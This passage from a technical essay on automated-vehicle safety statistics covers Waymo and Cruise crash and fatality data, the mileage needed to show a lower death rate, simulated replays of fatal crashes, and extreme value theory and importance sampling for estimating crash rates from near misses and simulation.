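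Based on the IIHS data, the effect could be larger. Of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 15 (45%) were in crashes with an injury or of unknown severity, compared with 42% for human drivers. Crash severity therefore doesn't visibly differ, although a sample of 33 could easily miss a difference. Most of the benefit in that study comes from having fewer crashes.

Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the overall result. It is less informative about the 95% reduction for serious injuries, which has no matching airbag measure.

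A rough limit on the effect of empty cars is still possible. Suppose half of Waymo's miles are empty, empty miles are as risky as occupied ones, and every victim was inside the Waymo car. Filling the empty cars would then double the injuries, lowering the reductions to 64% for injury crashes and 90% for serious ones. Under the first two assumptions, the true effect must be smaller, because many of the victims are pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. Teoh and his colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public, unless the empty cars also add to the traffic.

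## Fatal crashes and the limits of mileage

Waymo's figures for serious crashes include deaths but don't report them separately. Measuring deaths alone takes much more driving because they are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research institute RAND, gives 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of American driving in 2013. A fleet therefore has to drive about seventy times as far to learn as much about deaths as about injuries.

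### How far a fleet must drive

If each mile is treated as a trial, the rule of three gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. The distance is three divided by the human death rate per mile. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same calculation for injuries gives 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet would cover in about two months.

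The 275 million mile requirement applies to a fleet that has had no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have had some, and under it the requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death, 578 million after two and 711 million after three.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still if the improvement is modest. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate. The distance is

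n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The value of z is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%, where power is the test's chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it needs about 5 billion miles for 50% power and 11 billion for 80%. If it has only 5% fewer, it needs 215 billion miles for 80% power. The report also gives a figure of 8.8 billion miles, but that is the distance needed to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, which takes about 96 deaths, rather than to detect an improvement.

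*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such formulas rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution, and it matters little for a 20% improvement, where the test would involve more than 40 deaths. It matters a lot for large improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives about 578 million. That is still far below the billions of miles people often quote, so a very safe fleet could drive enough miles to demonstrate its improvement within a few years.

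### The deaths so far

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million, but by the end of June 2026, at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars in the cities it reports on.

The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls it the first fatal crash involving an automated car with nobody inside. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car hit them and drove off.

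A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers and outside the five cities. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. In all three cases another vehicle started the crash, but Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, which is appropriate when the human benchmark does the same.

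At the 2013 national rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet with the average death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time, so Waymo's two deaths are no evidence of an improvement. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 2.4 times the national rate.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's record. It includes freeways, rural roads, motorcycles and heavy trucks, and it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's record includes any fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. A fair benchmark could be higher or lower. If it were twice the national rate, there would still be a 7% chance of two or fewer deaths without any improvement in safety.

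If nobody else dies after the Dallas crash, Waymo will need about 711 million miles in total to show that it matches the 2013 rate. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave in March 2026, it would reach that total in the summer of 2028, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

Waymo doesn't yet claim to have measured a reduction in deaths, but it gives two reasons to expect one. It says its cars are designed to mitigate or eliminate the leading causes of fatal crashes, which it lists as speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and unbelted passengers. It also cites simulations as evidence of a "tremendous potential" to reduce serious and fatal injuries.

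In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, called Waymo's message that it was already saving lives "hype". At the time, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, or about 250,000 miles at five miles per ride. Koopman calculated that at that rate it would need around 20 years without a death to reach 300 million miles. That timetable is out of date because the fleet now drives about sixteen times as far each week. His statistical objection still holds because the deaths that have occurred increase the mileage required.

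Koopman also points out that the calculation assumes no software update ever adds a defect. Waymo's mileage combines many software versions, so the older miles are relevant only to the extent that the newer software behaves like the old.

Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers take abundant precautions before a car goes on the road, so we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. For example, suppose an engineer was 90% sure beforehand that Waymo's cars would have 80% fewer deaths than average, and gave a 10% chance to their being no better than average. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are about 2.3 times as likely if the cars are no better, so the engineer's confidence should fall to 79%. The engineer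 can still reasonably believe that the cars save lives because of the engineering evidence, even though the death count weakens that belief.

### Cruise's collision figures and the October 2023 crash

In September 2023, shortly before its business collapsed, the General Motors-owned robotaxi company Cruise announced that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

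On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. IIHS lists the crash as one of two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut programmes down.

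The crash is consistent with Cruise's figures. A million miles is enough to compare minor collisions, because the human ride-hail drivers had about 65 collisions over that distance, but it is far too little to compare serious injuries. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers on San Francisco's surface streets have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a 68% chance of driving a million miles without one. A million miles provides almost no evidence about deaths.

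A longer test might not have exposed the problem either, if Cruise had only counted collisions. The crash with the pedestrian would have added one to the total, the same as a scraped bumper. A collision count also leaves out what the car did after it stopped, which caused some of the harm. In the harm formula, the failure made a crash more severe but didn't make crashes more frequent. An evaluator could have found the failure in advance only by testing what the car did with a person trapped underneath.

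The consequences for Cruise are an imperfect measure of how serious the technical failure was, though, because the regulator's complaint was partly about what the company had disclosed. A more candid company might have kept its permits.

### When every surprise is new

Cruise fixed that particular fault in the recall, but Koopman worries more generally that such fixes may never make a car safe. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he considers developing a car by driving it until something fails, fixing the fault and driving on. This works well if most of the danger comes from a limited number of hazards, because each will turn up eventually. But if surprises have a heavy tail, much of the danger comes from a huge number of hazards, each so rare that a fleet may never meet the same one twice.

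Suppose a new car has 80 moderately rare hazards, each causing a dangerous failure once per billion miles, and 20,000 extremely rare ones, each causing a dangerous failure once per trillion miles. Together they cause 10 dangerous failures per 100 million miles, 8 from the first group and 2 from the second. Suppose also that engineers fix every hazard perfectly the first time it causes a failure. The probability that a hazard with rate r is still unfixed after m miles is e^(−rm), which gives the expected failure rates below.

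| Miles driven | Failures from the 80 hazards, per 100 million miles | Failures from the 20,000 hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 billion | 2.94 | 2.00 | 4.94 |
| 5 billion | 0.05 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| 100 billion | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 700 billion | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first 5 billion miles cut the failure rate by 80%, and the next 95 billion hardly change it. If the acceptable limit is one failure per 100 million miles, the car reaches it only after about 700 billion miles, nearly a quarter of the miles Americans drive in a year. The extremely rare hazards account for a fifth of the original risk but almost all of the remaining risk. An aggregate metric would have shown rapid progress for years, nearly all of it from reducing the risk of the more common hazards.

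The example depends on each fix removing only one hazard. In practice, a single fix, such as teaching a car to brake for any unfamiliar object in its lane, may remove thousands. Koopman says that generalizing from observed surprises to classes of unusual situations will help, but he also wants cars to detect when a situation is new so that they can stay safe without understanding it. Developers' logs provide some evidence of whether real surprises are as spread out as in the example. If the same failures keep recurring, most of the risk comes from hazards developers can find, but fixing past failures will achieve little if nearly every one is the first of its kind.

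Waymo argues that at its scale, challenging situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly, and that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars handled them badly. This is a good argument about hazards that recur. The injury total also includes injuries from hazards that don't recur, and it is 82% below the human benchmark. The heavy tail of rare hazards may slow further progress, but any injuries it has already caused are in that total. The death count is less reassuring, because a hazard that causes one death in several hundred million miles may not have appeared yet.

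### Whether serious injuries predict deaths

It would be useful to estimate the effect on deaths without waiting for deaths to occur. Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark, and if fatal crashes are of the same kinds as serious ones, deaths should fall too. National figures on crash types allow a rough test of that assumption. The head-on entries in the first and last columns come from crashes with an airbag deployment, because Waymo doesn't give a separate injury count for head-on crashes.

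| Crash type | Share of injury crashes expected from human drivers in Waymo's cities | Share of US fatal crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection or angle | 39% | 19% | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 17% | 7% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 9% | 18% | 93% |
| Head-on | 3% | 11% | 31% |

Intersection and front-to-rear crashes make up more than half of injury crashes but about a quarter of fatal ones, while pedestrian and head-on crashes account for a much larger share of deaths. These differences largely offset each other. Waymo has cut front-to-rear crashes by only about half, but these are seldom fatal, and it does very well with pedestrians. Head-on crashes, however, are often fatal, and Waymo has reduced them the least of the four types.

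If Waymo's reduction for each type also applied to fatal crashes, fatal crashes of these four types would fall by about 75%. Uncertainty about head-on crashes alone widens that estimate to a range of 63% to 83%. The four types account for 55% of American fatal crashes. In much of the rest, a car leaves the road without hitting another vehicle, and Waymo has almost eliminated injuries from single-vehicle crashes. The mix of crash types among fatal crashes is therefore no reason to expect the benefit to disappear.

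A more serious problem is that fatal crashes of a given type may have different causes from nonfatal ones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol impairment is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Replacing a drunk driver with a computer removes the danger from that driver, but replacing a careful driver whom a drunk driver hits helps much less, because the computer would face the same drunk driver.

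The deaths so far fit this concern. By Waymo's stated criteria, both deaths before July 2026 count among its roughly three serious crashes. Over comparable driving, humans would have had about 58 serious crashes and, at the national rate, three deaths. If deaths had fallen by 95%, Waymo should have had about 0.15 of them, and the chance of two or more would be around 1%. If the human benchmark were six deaths instead of three, that chance would be 4%. With the three-death benchmark and an 82% reduction, it would be 10%.

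This is some evidence against applying the 95% reduction to deaths, but it doesn't rule out a reduction of around 80%. It compares two events with an imperfect benchmark, and the count of serious injuries may be too low because it omits cases Waymo marks as unknown. Serious injuries are still the best early indicator from the road, as long as nobody treats the percentage as a forecast for deaths.

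### Replaying fatal crashes in simulation

Another approach starts from crashes that have already killed people. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the fatal crashes that human drivers had between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo operated. They then replaced a human-driven vehicle with a simulated Waymo. This is narrower than simulating traffic in general, because every scenario comes from a real fatal crash.

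The researchers tested Waymo both as the initiator, the road user whose action started the crash (for example, by running a red light), and as the responder, who had to react. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the team simulated 72 crashes, with a separate test for each vehicle when two were involved. That made 91 simulations, 52 of them with Waymo as the initiator, according to Safe Car News' *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions*.

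Waymo avoided every simulated crash in which it was the initiator and 82% of the other 39, in which it was the responder. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were ones in which another vehicle hit it from behind. It avoided or mitigated all 20 crashes that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

The perfect result for initiators is less surprising than it looks, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights doesn't begin the crashes that speeding and red-light running cause. Even if the 52 simulations were independent and the simulator were exact, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The responder result is more informative because the car has to cope with someone else's mistake.

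A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared Waymo with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober human driver who is watching the developing danger. The researchers left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder from behind. Of the remaining simulations, 16 developed into a conflict that called for evasive action.

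In those 16, Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the NIEON model reduced it by 84%. An attentive human driver would therefore have removed most of the danger, though Waymo left less than half as much risk as the model (7% of the original, compared with 16%). A comparison with average human drivers, who are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones, doesn't separate the benefit of paying attention from any skill beyond it. The test also has the model approach the scene as Waymo did, including at the same speed and position, so it compares only their reactions, and both drivers benefit from Waymo's earlier caution.

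These studies can examine dozens of fatal scenarios from a single suburb, while Waymo's whole fleet has encountered only a few on the road. But Waymo employees did the work, and it depends on reconstructions of crashes that nobody recorded in full. Chandler's wide suburban roads may also differ from San Francisco's streets. The simulated car could do nothing in crashes where another vehicle hit it from behind, which resemble the one in Tempe.

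However good the simulation, testing an automated car on crashes that human drivers had can show which deaths it would prevent, but not which new ones it would cause. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would probably know that she was under the car, so even a complete list of human crashes might contain nothing like Cruise's failure.

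## Estimating crashes from near misses

A single intersection may have only one or two crashes of a given kind in a year, so an engineer who changes its traffic lights could wait several years to learn whether the change helped. Near misses, which road-safety researchers call traffic conflicts, are much more frequent. A traffic conflict is an encounter in which two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed.

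Researchers traditionally estimated crashes by counting conflicts and multiplying by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko of Purdue University abandoned that ratio in a 2006 article. They estimated the chance of a crash at each intersection from how close its near misses came, without using crash records. Their technical report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, gives the fullest account of the work.

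### Measuring how close a near miss came

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 5, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the TTC is 3 seconds. Researchers keep the lowest TTC from each encounter, and a value of zero means the road users collided.

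That version suits cars following each other in a lane. For turning and crossing traffic, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) use a two-dimensional version in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They draw lines from the corners of each vehicle in the direction of its motion relative to the other, find the shortest distance at which a line meets the other vehicle, and divide that distance by the relative speed. If no line meets the other vehicle, the two aren't on a collision course and the TTC is infinite.

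Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the second one reaching it. A negative PET would mean that both were there at once, which is a crash. Unlike time to collision (TTC), PET doesn't depend on a guess about what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

Both measures help estimate the probability of a failure in the harm formula, but not its severity, because neither captures how hard the vehicles would have hit each other.

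Analysts usually put a minus sign in front of these times, so that more dangerous encounters have larger values. A PET of 1.2 seconds becomes −1.2, and a crash is any value of zero or above. Analysts then have to estimate how often values reach zero, using a sample in which none did.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, which is also used to predict sea levels and large insurance claims, can be used to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. It rests on a theorem similar to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend to follow a bell curve. If the maxima of large samples settle into a stable pattern, that pattern belongs to one family of distributions, regardless of how the individual values are distributed.

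One approach, called block maxima, divides the observation period into equal blocks and keeps the largest value in each. These maxima follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here G(z) is the probability that the largest value in a block is no more than z. The location μ shifts the distribution, the scale σ sets its spread, and ξ is the tail index. With the signs reversed as above, the probability of a crash in a block is 1 − G(0).

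The other approach keeps every value above a threshold u. The excess y, the amount by which a value passes the threshold, follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tail index is the same in both distributions, but the scale generally differs. The threshold approach discards less data, because a busy quarter of an hour may contain several close encounters and block maxima keep only the closest. But near misses cluster at busy times, and Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval Road Safety Intervention* that treating clustered values as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. A common remedy is to keep only the worst value in each cluster.

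The tail index ξ determines whether the values have an upper limit and how quickly the probability of exceeding a given level falls as that level rises. If ξ is positive, there is no upper limit and the probability falls slowly, as a power of the excess over the threshold. With ξ = 0.5, doubling an already large excess cuts the probability to about a quarter. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially and the block maxima follow the Gumbel distribution, which researchers also use to forecast rare outputs of language models. If ξ is negative, no value can be more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If that limit is below zero on the reversed scale, crashes have zero probability under the model.

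Another way to express the result is the return level, the value that the process exceeds on average once in a stated period. If p is the chance of exceeding it in one block, the level is

z = μ − (σ/ξ) × [1 − (−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ)]

With 15-minute blocks and about 12 hours of daylight a day, an event expected once a year has a probability of p = 1/17,651 per block. For one intersection, Songchitruksa and Tarko's return levels correspond to a PET of 0.26 seconds for one year and 0.09 seconds for four, both just short of a crash. The same model estimates 0.4 crashes in four years, and one actually occurred.

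A threshold that is too low includes ordinary driving, which the theory doesn't describe, and biases the estimate, while one that is too high leaves too few values for a precise estimate. Above a suitable threshold, the average excess should change linearly as the threshold rises, and the tail index should stay about the same. Analysts check these conditions on graphs and normally take the lowest threshold that meets them, which still leaves room for judgement. In *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, Liu (2025) instead fits one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a generalized Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold between them from the data.

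### From 311 near misses to a crash rate

At one busy intersection, Songchitruksa and Tarko recorded 311 PETs of six seconds or less in eight hours. Most people wouldn't call six seconds a near miss, but much shorter times are scarce. With the threshold at six seconds, their generalized Pareto distribution has σ = 1.2588 and ξ = −0.1775. They made this distribution for a simulation and required it to match the 18 crashes on record, so the example below illustrates the calculation but doesn't test it.

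A crash lies six seconds beyond the threshold, so the chance that one of these encounters becomes a crash is

(1 − 0.1775 × 6/1.2588)^(1/0.1775) = 0.154^5.63 ≈ 0.000026

or about one in 38,000. At 311 encounters every eight hours, the 17,651 daylight hours in four years would contain about 686,000 of them, giving 18 crashes.

The next table varies the tail index and adjusts the scale to keep the average excess at 1.07 seconds in every row.

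| Tail index | Crashes in four years |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.8 |
| −0.1775 | 18 |
| −0.15 | 106 |
| −0.10 | 545 |
| 0 | 2,506 |

Moving the index from −0.20 to −0.15 multiplies the estimated number of crashes by more than a hundred, and the data can't determine the index that precisely. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.047 for 311 independent encounters, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to −0.09. Across that interval, the crash estimate ranges from zero to roughly 700.

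The 18 recorded crashes are far more informative than the near misses, since they are consistent with a long-run average of 11 to 28 crashes per four years. But they took four years to collect, while the near misses took a day. Using simulated post-encroachment times (PETs), Songchitruksa (2004), in *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation*, estimated that a few weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash counts.

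### Comparing the estimates with recorded crashes

For their main test, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed 16 intersections with traffic lights for eight hours each. They measured PETs by going through the video frame by frame, because automatic detection wasn't accurate enough. They dropped four intersections with too few short PETs and fitted block-maxima models to the other 12, using up to three of the largest values in each 15-minute block and letting the location vary with traffic. Unlike the curve in the worked example, these models used no crash data. The researchers then compared the results with right-angle crashes recorded in daylight between 1997 and 2000. These are the six intersections with the most crashes:

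| Site | Recorded crashes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 18 | 36 | 0–850 |
| 87909 | 7 | 10 | 0–657 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4–1,981 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 87906 | 6 | 6 | 0–169 |
| 97911 | 4 | 0 | 0–253 |

The recorded number of crashes fell within the interval at nine of the 12 sites, but this is weak support when an interval runs from 0 to 850. Without site 97903, the correlation between estimates and recorded crashes was 0.93. Leaving out site 97901 as well lowers it to about 0.64.

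For the 11 sites other than 97903, the estimates add up to 53 crashes and the records to 51, but these totals are close only because large errors cancel. The estimate for site 97901 was too high by about 18, while six sites with estimates of zero had 16 crashes between them. At those six sites the fitted tail index was negative, which limits how severe the modeled events can be, and in most cases that limit fell short of a crash.

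Some of the correlation may also reflect exposure, since busier intersections have more near misses and more crashes. In a separate regression analysis, counts of short PETs explained the differences in crashes between intersections only slightly better than traffic volume did. For individual conflict zones within intersections, traffic volume explained the differences slightly better.

Liu and colleagues ran a more recent test with simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. They compared a standard rule-based driver model with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Each model simulated the morning peak hour five times at each intersection. The researchers fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the lowest TTCs and compared the predicted crash rates with police records for 2021 to 2023.

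Liu and colleagues found that near misses from the machine-learning model gave predictions in line with the crash records, while those from the rule-based model gave no meaningful prediction. The rule-based model ran on its default settings, which made the comparison somewhat unfair, and the researchers think the lack of local calibration probably explains its failure. Agreement with three years of records is also a weak test when crashes are few. Seven crashes in four years, for example, are consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from 0.7 to 3.6 a year.

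The machine-learning model also generated crashes, but counting them predicted the real crash rate poorly. Its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, and the crashes it generated were unrealistic. Extrapolating from realistic near misses worked better in this case.

Automated vehicles could supply far more data than a camera at an intersection. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anis and colleagues calculated two-dimensional TTC from automated vehicles' sensor data. They used generalized extreme value models to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A fleet that records every encounter could quickly collect weeks' worth of near misses, which would address the main weakness of the Purdue study.

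### The shifted power law

Extreme values also matter for simulating traffic, because a simulator in which drivers never do anything unusual will produce no crashes. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how often drivers and automated systems depart from a model's predictions. They used a neural network to predict each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction, then measured how many standard deviations the actual acceleration was from the prediction.

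If δ is the probability of a deviation larger than x, their shifted power law is

x = a(δ^k − 1), or equivalently δ = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive and k is negative. This is a generalized Pareto distribution with tail index |k| and scale a|k|. It fitted data from the United States, Europe and China closely, explaining about 97% of the variation on average. Across these datasets, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution would predict. The shifted power law was off by only about 12%.

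The comparison probably exaggerates how badly a normal distribution fits. If the baseline has a standard deviation of 1, a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4% of accelerations were more than five standard deviations from the prediction. No distribution with a standard deviation of 1 can have more than 4% of its values that far from its mean. The network's standard deviations were therefore probably too small, and a wider normal distribution would have fit much better. The case for a heavy tail is still reasonable, because Chen and colleagues also tried two other heavy-tailed distributions, which were wrong by about a factor of ten.

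With the parameter a fixed at 5, the average tail index was 0.210 for human drivers and 0.209 for automated vehicles. The researchers suggest that the similarity may come from automated systems learning by imitation. A simple controller designed for stability had an index of 0.127, so automated driving doesn't have to share the human pattern. The averages combine very different roads and systems. When the researchers let a vary, the index ranged from 0.015 to 0.81.

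Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic with both distributions. With the normal distribution, human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real crash rate would produce about 70.

| Crashes per million miles | Real-world reference | Simulated with the shifted power law |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 3.1 |
| Automated vehicles | 0.6–1.0 | 1.3 |

The simulated rates don't differ significantly from the real ones, but judging from the reported test statistics, each rate seems to come from about ten crashes or fewer, which is too few to detect a twofold error reliably. The simulation shows that two kinds of driver can have almost the same tail index but different crash rates. The index describes how quickly deviations become rarer as they get larger, while the number of crashes also depends on how large the deviations are and how much room the vehicle leaves for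 them.

### What a fall in near misses says about crashes

In the threshold approach, the crash rate is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that one becomes a crash. That chance depends on both the scale and the tail index, so an improvement can come from any of the three. Here are some possible results of a safety measure at the intersection in the worked example:

| Change | Encounters in eight hours | Crashes in four years |
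|---|---|---|
| None | 311 | 18 |
| 30% fewer encounters | 218 | 13 |
| Scale 5% lower, so every excess is 5% smaller | 311 | 2.6 |
| Tail index falls to −0.20, average excess unchanged | 311 | 0.8 |
| 30% fewer encounters, but tail index rises to −0.15 | 218 | 106 × 0.7 = 74 |

In the second row, near misses of every severity and crashes both become 30% less frequent. The tail index stays the same because the most dangerous encounters improved by the same proportion as the rest. In the fourth row, a count of near misses would show no benefit even though crashes fall by 96%. In the last row, the count would fall, which would look like an improvement, even though crashes quadruple.

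The rare part can improve even when the tail index doesn't change. In the scale row, the index is constant and the average PET rises by only about 0.05 seconds, but crashes fall by 85%.

These changes also need very different amounts of data to detect. If encounters are independent, one eight-hour day before and one after would be enough to detect the 30% fall in the number of encounters. Detecting the change in tail index from −0.1775 to −0.20 with 80% power would take about 21,000 encounters, or 67 such days, in each period. A short study can therefore detect a general improvement but will usually miss one confined to the tail.

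Real studies often assume that the tail index doesn't change, because it is so hard to estimate. Hewett and colleagues studied a measure that gives pedestrians a five-second head start before turning cars get a green light. They compared PETs before and after its introduction at eight intersections, and used seven unchanged intersections for comparison. Their model lets the scale change between the periods but gives both the same tail index, so it can't detect the kind of change in the table's fourth row. Hewett and colleagues mention that Guo and colleagues (2020) let both parameters vary in a study of two intersections in Vancouver.

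### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

Every estimate in this section assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. If crashes have other causes, we can't estimate their rate from near misses, however much data we have. Two of the Purdue sites show how the assumption can fail.

At site 97903, traffic backed up into the intersection, and slow cars in the queue blocked the crossing traffic. This produced many very short PETs that posed little danger. A one-second PET behind a crawling car is much safer than one behind a car that has run a red light, but the model treated them alike. Even after Songchitruksa and Tarko removed the PETs of the slowest fifth of vehicles there, the estimate was 387 crashes, compared with seven on record.

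At site 97905, the model erred in the other direction, predicting no crashes when there had been seven in four years. It rained during the afternoon rush hour on the day of filming, and the PETs became longer, probably because people drove more cautiously. That one unrepresentative afternoon may be enough to explain the error, so this site is weaker evidence of a difference in causes.

Researchers have tried to select and measure near misses in ways that relate them more closely to crashes. *Application of extreme value theory for before-after road safety* concentrates on the most serious conflicts, which are rarer but resemble crashes more closely. *Validating the bivariate extreme value modeling approach for road safety estimation* combines different measures of closeness, since a danger may show up in one but not another. Either approach might have helped at site 97903, where the vehicles'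 speeds would have shown that most of the short PETs were harmless.

The assumption is harder to defend for automated vehicles. A human driver who often follows too closely will have many near misses and occasionally a crash, and the two plausibly lie on one scale. But an automated car may keep a safe distance for millions of miles and then hit something its software failed to recognize, and its earlier near misses may give no sign of that crash. The problem could be worse if the near misses come from the car's own sensor data, as in the study by Anis and colleagues, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and passes 30 centimetres away will not record a near miss.

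## Simulated driving that makes rare events frequent

Evaluators can learn little from near misses about crashes that come without warning. They can instead simulate traffic and count the crashes, but a realistic simulator produces crashes about as rarely as real roads do. Researchers at the University of Michigan make dangerous events far more common in simulation than on the road, then correct for the difference arithmetically.

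### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named the underlying problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which makes safety hard to measure and improve.

To see the effect on measurement, suppose a car crashes on a fraction p of its trips. Over n trips it will have about np crashes, and chance typically moves that count by √(np). The relative error is therefore

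√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

If a crash happens once in a million trips, estimating its rate with 10% error takes 100 crashes, or 100 million trips. Halving the crash rate doubles the number of trips needed, so the crash rates of safer cars are harder to measure.

Training has a similar problem. A neural network learns by averaging, over many examples, how a small change in each parameter would have altered its score. Ordinary driving adds almost nothing about safety to that average, but every example adds random variation. Liu and Feng prove that if one example in a million is dangerous, ignoring the rest cuts the variance of the average by a factor of at least a million. The proof assumes that ordinary examples cancel out exactly and that each varies as much as a dangerous one, which is most plausible early in training. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) noted that the network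 needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from dangers the car escaped.

Liu and Feng also argue that the difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events, and that it makes no essential difference whether their distribution has a long tail. This argument is right for measuring a crash rate, because the error depends only on the number of crashes. It is less convincing for Koopman's problem of fixing hazards one by one, because there it matters how many hazards the risk is spread across.

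### Importance sampling

The Michigan method rests on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that also works for rare outputs of language models. Let x stand for everything the other road users do during a trip, P(x) for the probability of x in real traffic, and c(x) for the chance that the car crashes if x happens. The crash rate per trip is

p = Σ P(x) × c(x)

Now choose a different distribution q, in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

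p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

This is an average over trips drawn from q, with each crash weighted by w(x) = P(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the tester simulates n trips from q, adds up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divides by n.

Suppose a car crashes whenever, and only when, another driver runs a red light in front of it, which happens on one trip in a million. In simulation, the tester makes the other driver run the light on one trip in a thousand, so each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.001 = 0.001. In 100,000 simulated trips there are about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 100,000 gives one in a million, the correct rate. The error in this estimate is about 10%. Getting the same error in ordinary traffic would take about 100 million trips.

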